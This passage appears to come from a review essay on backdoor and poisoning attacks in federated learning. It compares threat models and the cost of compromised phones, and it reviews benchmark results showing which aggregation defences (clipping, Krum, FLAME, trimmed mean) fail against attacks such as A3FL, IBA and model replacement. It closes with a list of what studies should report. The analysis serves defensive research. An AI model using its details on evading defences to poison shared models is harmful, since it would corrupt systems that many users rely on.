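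The comparison also requires everything else to stay the same, including the backdoor's goal and the clients' data, because these also affect how hard an attack is to stop. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, clipping stopped an attacker who knew the limit and took part in every round. In *Attack of the Tails*, clipping failed to stop a client that could only poison its data and took part in one round out of ten. The second attacker had less power but chose rare inputs, which few or no honest clients could correct.

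If an attack defeats a defence, an attacker who can do or knows more can also use it in the same setting. For example, if an attacker who can only change data defeats clipping, one who also controls training can do the same. But when an attacker who sees every update defeats a defence, an ordinary client may not be able to repeat the attack. The 55.6% against FLAME therefore indicates what two well-informed clients might do, and shouldn't be used to estimate the danger from one ordinary client.

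The case for assuming a limited attacker is that operators need to know the risk they are likely to face, because stronger protection can reduce accuracy. With one malicious client, clipping and fine-tuning left Fenaux and colleagues' model with 84% main-task accuracy and a 17% attack success rate, while Krum and fine-tuning gave 76% accuracy and a 12% success rate. An operator who expects at most one malicious client might reasonably prefer clipping, which keeps eight more points of accuracy and raises the attack success rate by five points. With eight malicious clients, accuracy hardly changes under either combination, but the attack success rate rises to 84% with clipping and 36% with Krum, so Krum looks like the better choice.

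Measuring the expected risk also requires knowing roughly how often each kind of attacker appears, which none of these experiments shows. The frequencies may change once a defence is in use, because attackers who learn about it can adapt. Kerckhoffs's principle supports assuming that attackers know the aggregation rule, but it gives much less support for assuming that they can read other clients' updates, because those are private data and not part of the defence's design.

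## Which of these assumptions match deployed systems, and how do results change under them?

How many malicious clients an operator should expect depends on how hard it is to become one. An attacker can take over devices that already take part in training, register fake clients, or be one of the organisations training the model.

### The price of a malicious client

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes what it takes to control large numbers of phones. The attacker can buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which means removing the restrictions on changing the system software. They can also rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by compromising a popular app. They then have to avoid malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices, and may need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its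 training tasks change.

Studies of attacks have assumed that up to 25% of clients are malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would take 250 million phones, or $6.25 billion at $25 each. Controlling 0.01% would take 100,000 phones and $2.5 million, before paying any engineers, while a lone attacker needs one phone.

Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone with a large botnet could use it for account theft, bank fraud or ransomware instead. That is a good reason to doubt very large attacks on a keyboard model, but it hardly applies to an attacker with one rooted phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an insider at the app's developer a more plausible way for an attacker to control over 10% of clients. Such an insider could probably control the server too, which most threat models rule out.

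Rooting also determines which attacks are possible. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the model a phone uses in production systems differs from the one it helps train. An attacker who only feeds bad data to the app therefore never sees the shared model. Attacks such as DOPA and SPA optimise a trigger against that model, so they require the attacker to have broken into the phone's training software.

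Fake clients (sybils) could be much cheaper, because one computer might imitate many phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude them by assuming that production systems already have adequate protection against them. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its attestation (the checks that a client is a genuine device running genuine software) before deploying federated learning. The advice is sensible, but their cost estimates hold only where attestation works. If anyone can join a service with a script, the price of a phone can't be used to estimate how many malicious clients to expect.

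Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in federated learning between organisations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They argue that poisoning would require several members to collude in breaking the contract, or one party to hack the others and risk prosecution. But a single dishonest hospital, or a dishonest employee with access to its training system, could attack without partners and without hacking other members. The contract makes this less likely but not technically harder. Percentages of malicious clients also mean little in such a small group, because one attacker among ten members is already 10% of the clients.

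### From a share of clients to a number per round

Shejwalkar and colleagues combine what the attacker controls, what they know and when they act into eight possible threat models, and call two of them practical:

- Data poisoning by up to about 0.1% of clients. The attacker prepares the bad data once, before training, and never sees the shared model.
- Model poisoning by up to about 0.01% of clients. The attacker has broken into the devices, sees the shared model whenever the server selects one of them, and adapts the attack from round to round.

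In both models, malicious clients may collude by exchanging data and updates. The shares of compromised clients are informed estimates from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, including a 2020 Google workshop. Nobody has counted them in a real system.

If malicious clients make up a fixed share of a large fleet, the number in a round depends only on that share and on K, the number of clients the server selects. Over the range of K that Avent and colleagues consider typical, the averages and the chances of two or more malicious clients in the same round are:

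| Share of malicious clients | K = 50 | K = 1,000 | K = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 on average; 0.001% chance of two or more | 0.1; 0.5% | 0.5; 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.05; 0.1% | 1; 26% | 5; 96% |
| 1% | 0.5; 9% | 10; almost 100% | 50; almost 100% |

If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the assumption of at most one malicious client per round fits all but the largest rounds well, but at 0.1% it fits only small rounds well. In a fleet of a billion phones, 0.01% is still 100,000 malicious clients, so the per-round limit can be realistic for phones even where assuming one malicious client in total (M = 1) is not.

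Chen and colleagues also call their threat model practical, but they assume that 1% to 10% of clients are compromised. They cite the high cost of compromising devices as a reason to keep the share small, yet theirs is 10 to 1,000 times as large as the ones above. This may be partly because they simulate 100 clients, so one malicious client is already 1%.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues' main result is that federated learning is far more robust at practical shares than earlier work had claimed. Their experiments test untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse on all inputs. They do not test backdoors. With plain averaging, they report these accuracies:

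| Task | Clients, and number per round | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000; 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000; 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000; 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of nine or ten percentage points is large for a system described as "highly robust". The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST. Its introduction, the source of these figures, gives a loss of ten points from model poisoning and two from data poisoning, but its results section gives about two and five respectively.

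These results involve very few malicious updates. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the server receives 25,000 updates during training, so malicious clients send about 25 of them if they make up 0.1% of all clients and about 2.5 if they make up 0.01%. The CIFAR-10 experiment has 1,000 clients, so 0.1% is one client and 0.01% would be a tenth of a client. The data-poisoning result on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% therefore describes a single attacker who takes part about 25 times.

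The way Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage also favours plain averaging. Their model-poisoning attack multiplies the update by a huge factor, such as 10^20, and they say one such update stops all further learning. With 2.5 malicious updates expected, the chance that none arrives is about 8%, so most runs should end with a useless model. But they report the maximum accuracy the model reaches under attack, which appears to include the rounds before the first malicious update. This makes sense if the operator notices the collapse and restores an earlier copy, but a successful backdoor causes no such collapse for the operator to notice.

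Simple defences worked very well against these attacks. With norm-bounding (the clipping rule described earlier), Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, accuracy fell by less than five points under norm-bounding and did not fall under the other two rules. Norm-bounding also takes little computation because the server measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair, which is about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients.

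For groups of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning, carried out by the customers or patients whose records the organisations hold. They either spread the malicious users evenly across the organisations or concentrated them in a few. In their example of concentration, all 50 users of one of the 50 organisations are malicious, so that organisation trains entirely on poisoned data. Neither arrangement noticeably reduced overall accuracy, even with plain averaging.

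Khan and colleagues later ran a larger test, training a word-prediction model on posts by about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. An untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious but no damage when the share was low, though they put the threshold at 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. At 2%, the server would receive about 1,500 malicious updates over the test's 1,500 rounds, far more than the handful that reduced accuracy in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests.

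Khan and colleagues take the contrast as a reason to use datasets made for federated learning. But their attack also did not rely on one very large update, and their server applied the average through Adam, a training method that adjusts each step to the size of recent ones. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

### What carries over to backdoors

An untargeted attack has to outweigh honest clients' training on ordinary inputs. A backdoor can use inputs that honest clients rarely or never have, so their training doesn't correct it. Shejwalkar and colleagues make this point in an appendix, noting that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences but has no effect on overall accuracy even without a defence.

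Their result for plain averaging is therefore weak evidence about backdoors. A share of 0.01% gave the attacker about 2.5 updates on FEMNIST, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one to plant a backdoor by model replacement. Model replacement relies on a large update, which norm-bounding would stop, but in *Attack of the Tails*, data poisoning with rare images still got past clipping with 50 poisoned updates. Neither comparison is exact, because the tasks and the timing differ.

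Khan and colleagues raise the same difficulty in their review of 50 defence papers. They identify six weaknesses in how researchers test defences. They measure the effects of these weaknesses using untargeted attacks, usually by 20% of clients, but some of the weaknesses matter just as much for backdoors.

About 40% of the papers used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. FLDetector is a defence that compares each client's update with a prediction from its earlier ones. When Khan and colleagues designed an attack against it, some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one of their test settings, and on FEMNIST every malicious client escaped. The backdoor attacks that pass Krum by staying close to honest updates exploit the same kind of gap in testing.

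Only 24% of the papers tested a cross-device system. Khan and colleagues point out that FLDetector and FedRecover, which tries to repair a poisoned model from stored updates, both need a history of each client's updates, and a phone that takes part only once has none. This limitation does not depend on the attacker's goal, so it applies fully to a lone malicious phone. FedRecover also needed about 200 GB of storage in one of Khan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a small dataset.

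About half of the papers gave all clients similar data. Under one attack on Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues measured 80% accuracy with the trimmed mean on moderately uneven data and 59% on very uneven data. They explain that uneven data spreads out the honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to tell apart from them, which should also help a backdoor attacker. Only 4% of the papers reported results for individual clients, though an overall average can hide a backdoor that affects only one group of users.

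Around 30% of the papers relied on MNIST. An attack that lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10 lowered it by less than one point on MNIST, and Khan and colleagues conclude that MNIST is intrinsically robust. For backdoors, however, which dataset is easier to attack depends on the trigger. Dao and colleagues measured a success rate of 92% on FEMNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10 for a backdoor on rare images with no defence in place. A3FL, which optimises its trigger, had a success rate of 60% on FEMNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

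About 40% of the papers used a slower form of training in which each client contributes one gradient step per round. Khan and colleagues recommend federated averaging instead because it converges faster and leaves the attacker less time to do damage. This recommendation may be wrong, because a backdoor planted near convergence lasts longer than an early one. Faster training reaches convergence sooner, so it does not protect a model that continues to train after converging.

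### What federated learning platforms provide

Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer federated averaging, but only three list any rule designed to resist poisoning. IBM's platform has Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower have Krum and a related rule, Bulyan. Tests without a defence are therefore closer to common practice than they may seem. However, the survey covers what the software offers, and operators can add a defence or leave an available one switched off.

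The survey also covers whether the server sees each update. Chen and colleagues say that more than half of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation, and use this to criticise attacks that assume the server sees only a sum. Their table shows five of nine platforms without it, but two of those five, from Google and Microsoft, are listed only as simulators. Of the seven platforms listed for real deployments, four have secure aggregation and the other three offer homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, which also allow computation on data that the server cannot read.

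An operator who hides individual updates from the server cannot run Krum, FLAME or FoolsGold in their ordinary form. So it is no safer to assume that the server sees every update, as most defence papers do, than to assume that it doesn't, as attackers do.

### Backdoors with random selection and unreliable devices

In a 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues tested backdoors under conditions they consider realistic. Their setup has 100 clients, with ten selected at random each round, and uses plain averaging with no defence. Between 1% and 10% of clients are malicious. These clients can share their past updates with each other but cannot see honest clients' updates, and they are not supposed to scale up their own.

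The "practical" setting has unevenly divided data, slow devices that train for fewer passes, and uploads that sometimes fail. The "ideal" setting has evenly divided data (except on FEMNIST, which keeps its natural division by writer) and identical, reliable devices. Chen and colleagues average the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds and report how much it varies across those rounds, because a single final value might come from a lucky round.

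In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. In the practical one, the results depended much more on the task:

- On hospital records (Texas100), the attack on rare inputs stayed effective, while model replacement, Neurotoxin and the distributed attack did much worse.
- On shopping records (Purchase100), the distributed attack had a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement mostly failed.
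- On CIFAR-10 and on two text tasks, news topics and film reviews, several attacks still reached high success rates.

Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker, and the success rate of some attacks was high on average but varied widely from round to round. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the danger, though backdoors remain a real threat.

The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. Chen and colleagues argue forcefully against fixed participation, calculating that an attacker might need 71 of 100 clients. But as they describe the two settings they compare, the server selects clients at random in both, and the differences are in data, devices and connections. The comparison therefore does not measure how much random selection weakens an attack.

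The participation rate still favors a lone attacker. With one malicious client among 100, the server would select it about 200 times in the 2,000 rounds of an image task and 50 times in the 500 rounds of the other tasks. The preprint doesn't state an attack window. If the attack continues throughout training, the success rates are for a backdoor that is still being reinforced, and they don't measure how long it would last after the attack stops.

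The test rules ban scaling, which model replacement needs to work. A distributed attack splits a trigger among several malicious clients, but at the 1% level there is only one. Poor results for these two attacks may therefore reflect the test rules more than the difficulty of attacking a real system.

The preprint is also unfinished. It contains a note in which an author asks why the team chose these attacks, and several citations are empty. It presents most results as graphs without exact values. It also leaves the triggers, target labels, proportions of poisoned data and scaling factors for a later release, so nobody could rerun the experiments exactly from this description.

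### Attacks and defences under one protocol

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark, BackFed, because earlier papers differed on almost every setting and contained programming errors. Many attacks, for example, added the trigger after preprocessing, but a real attacker can only change the image itself.

In the main protocol, clients are selected at random, 10% of clients are malicious, and 300 clean rounds follow the 300 attack rounds. A malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. On CIFAR-10, the model trains with the defence for 300 rounds before an attack to adapt to the defence's new rule.

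Equal conditions changed the ranking of attacks. As described earlier, the distributed attack fell behind an ordinary fixed trigger, while the two attacks with optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA, came out well ahead. The CIFAR-10 results for defences that change the aggregation rule are below. The columns under random selection give the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

| Rule | Fixed trigger, random selection | A3FL, random selection | IBA, random selection | Fixed trigger, one round with scaled updates |
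|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Median | 60% | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Krum | 5% | 32% | 100% | 76% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11% | 65% | 61% | 0% |
| Clipping | 49% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The trimmed mean looks excellent against one round of scaled updates but worse than no defence under random selection. Krum shows the opposite pattern, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the scaled updates. A lone attacker sends only one update, so the 76% should not count as evidence about M = 1. Krum kept the same kind of attack below 1% on FEMNIST.

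The server learning rate may explain part of the difference, since it would be surprising if the trimmed mean or FoolsGold made a fixed trigger more effective. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. The backdoor was weaker with plain averaging than with the trimmed mean, but it lasted 263 rounds after the attack instead of 20. As described earlier, low and high learning rates produce the same contrast. If some rules in the table moved the model in larger steps than others, the differences in results partly reflect step size.

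The robust learning rate, which reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction, was the only rule that kept IBA's success rate below 100%. A3FL and the fixed trigger had low average success rates under this rule, but both reached 100% at some point in those runs. The rule also reduced main-task accuracy. In a test without any attack, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 68.2% with Krum, 27.9% with the robust learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

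The benchmark also tested defences that try to identify malicious updates. Multi-Krum did best on CIFAR-10, where it identified 83% of them and held the fixed trigger to 12%, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. A real server that selects clients at random does not have this number. In rounds without an attacker, Multi-Krum flagged no honest updates because the number it was given was zero. FLAME, which was not given the number, wrongly flagged 39% of updates in those rounds.

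FLAME caught only 12% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and the fixed trigger succeeded 84% of the time. FLAME did far better than Multi-Krum in the tests by Obioma and colleagues described earlier, but they divided the data evenly and averaged over six attacks. The ranking also depends on the task. On FEMNIST with the fixed trigger, FLAME caught 69% of the malicious updates and Multi-Krum caught only 26%, even though Multi-Krum was given the number of malicious updates.

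The tasks differ in difficulty for the attacker even under a common protocol. An attacker who controls 10% of clients has an average of one malicious client per round on CIFAR-10, three on FEMNIST, five in the tweet task and ten in the Reddit task. The tweet task has 660,120 users, so the attacker controls about 66,000 of them, which would cost $1.65 million in $25 phones. In the two text tasks, model replacement without a defence stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack. That result comes from a large coalition, so it is not evidence for or against a similar backdoor planted by one account.

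### What a study has to report

These disagreements often come down to settings that a paper could state in a sentence or two. To compare one backdoor result with another, a reader needs at least the following:

- The number of clients in total, the number per round, and the number that are malicious. A percentage alone is not enough, because 10% can mean one malicious client per round or ten.
- How many poisoned updates the server actually received in each run, and how many rounds contained more than one. If the server selects clients at random, the study should repeat the experiment with different draws and report the spread.
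- What the malicious clients share. If they use the same trigger, data or past updates, the result does not describe attackers who work alone.
- Whether each malicious client is a hijacked device, a fake account or a member organisation. The reader can then judge whether the assumed number is affordable, and whether such an attacker could see the shared model at all.
- When the attack begins and ends, and how far training has progressed by then.
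- The server learning rate and the weight of each client, with the same values for every defence unless the defence itself requires a change.
- How the study divides the data among clients, and whether any honest client has examples that would correct the backdoor.
- The attack success rate before the first poisoned update, its average and peak during the attack, and its value after a stated number of clean rounds.
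- What the defence knows. Multi-Krum with the exact number of malicious updates is a different defence from Multi-Krum with a guess.
- Main-task accuracy with the defence running and nobody attacking, including separate figures for clients or classes with unusual data, and the share of honest updates that the defence rejects in those rounds.
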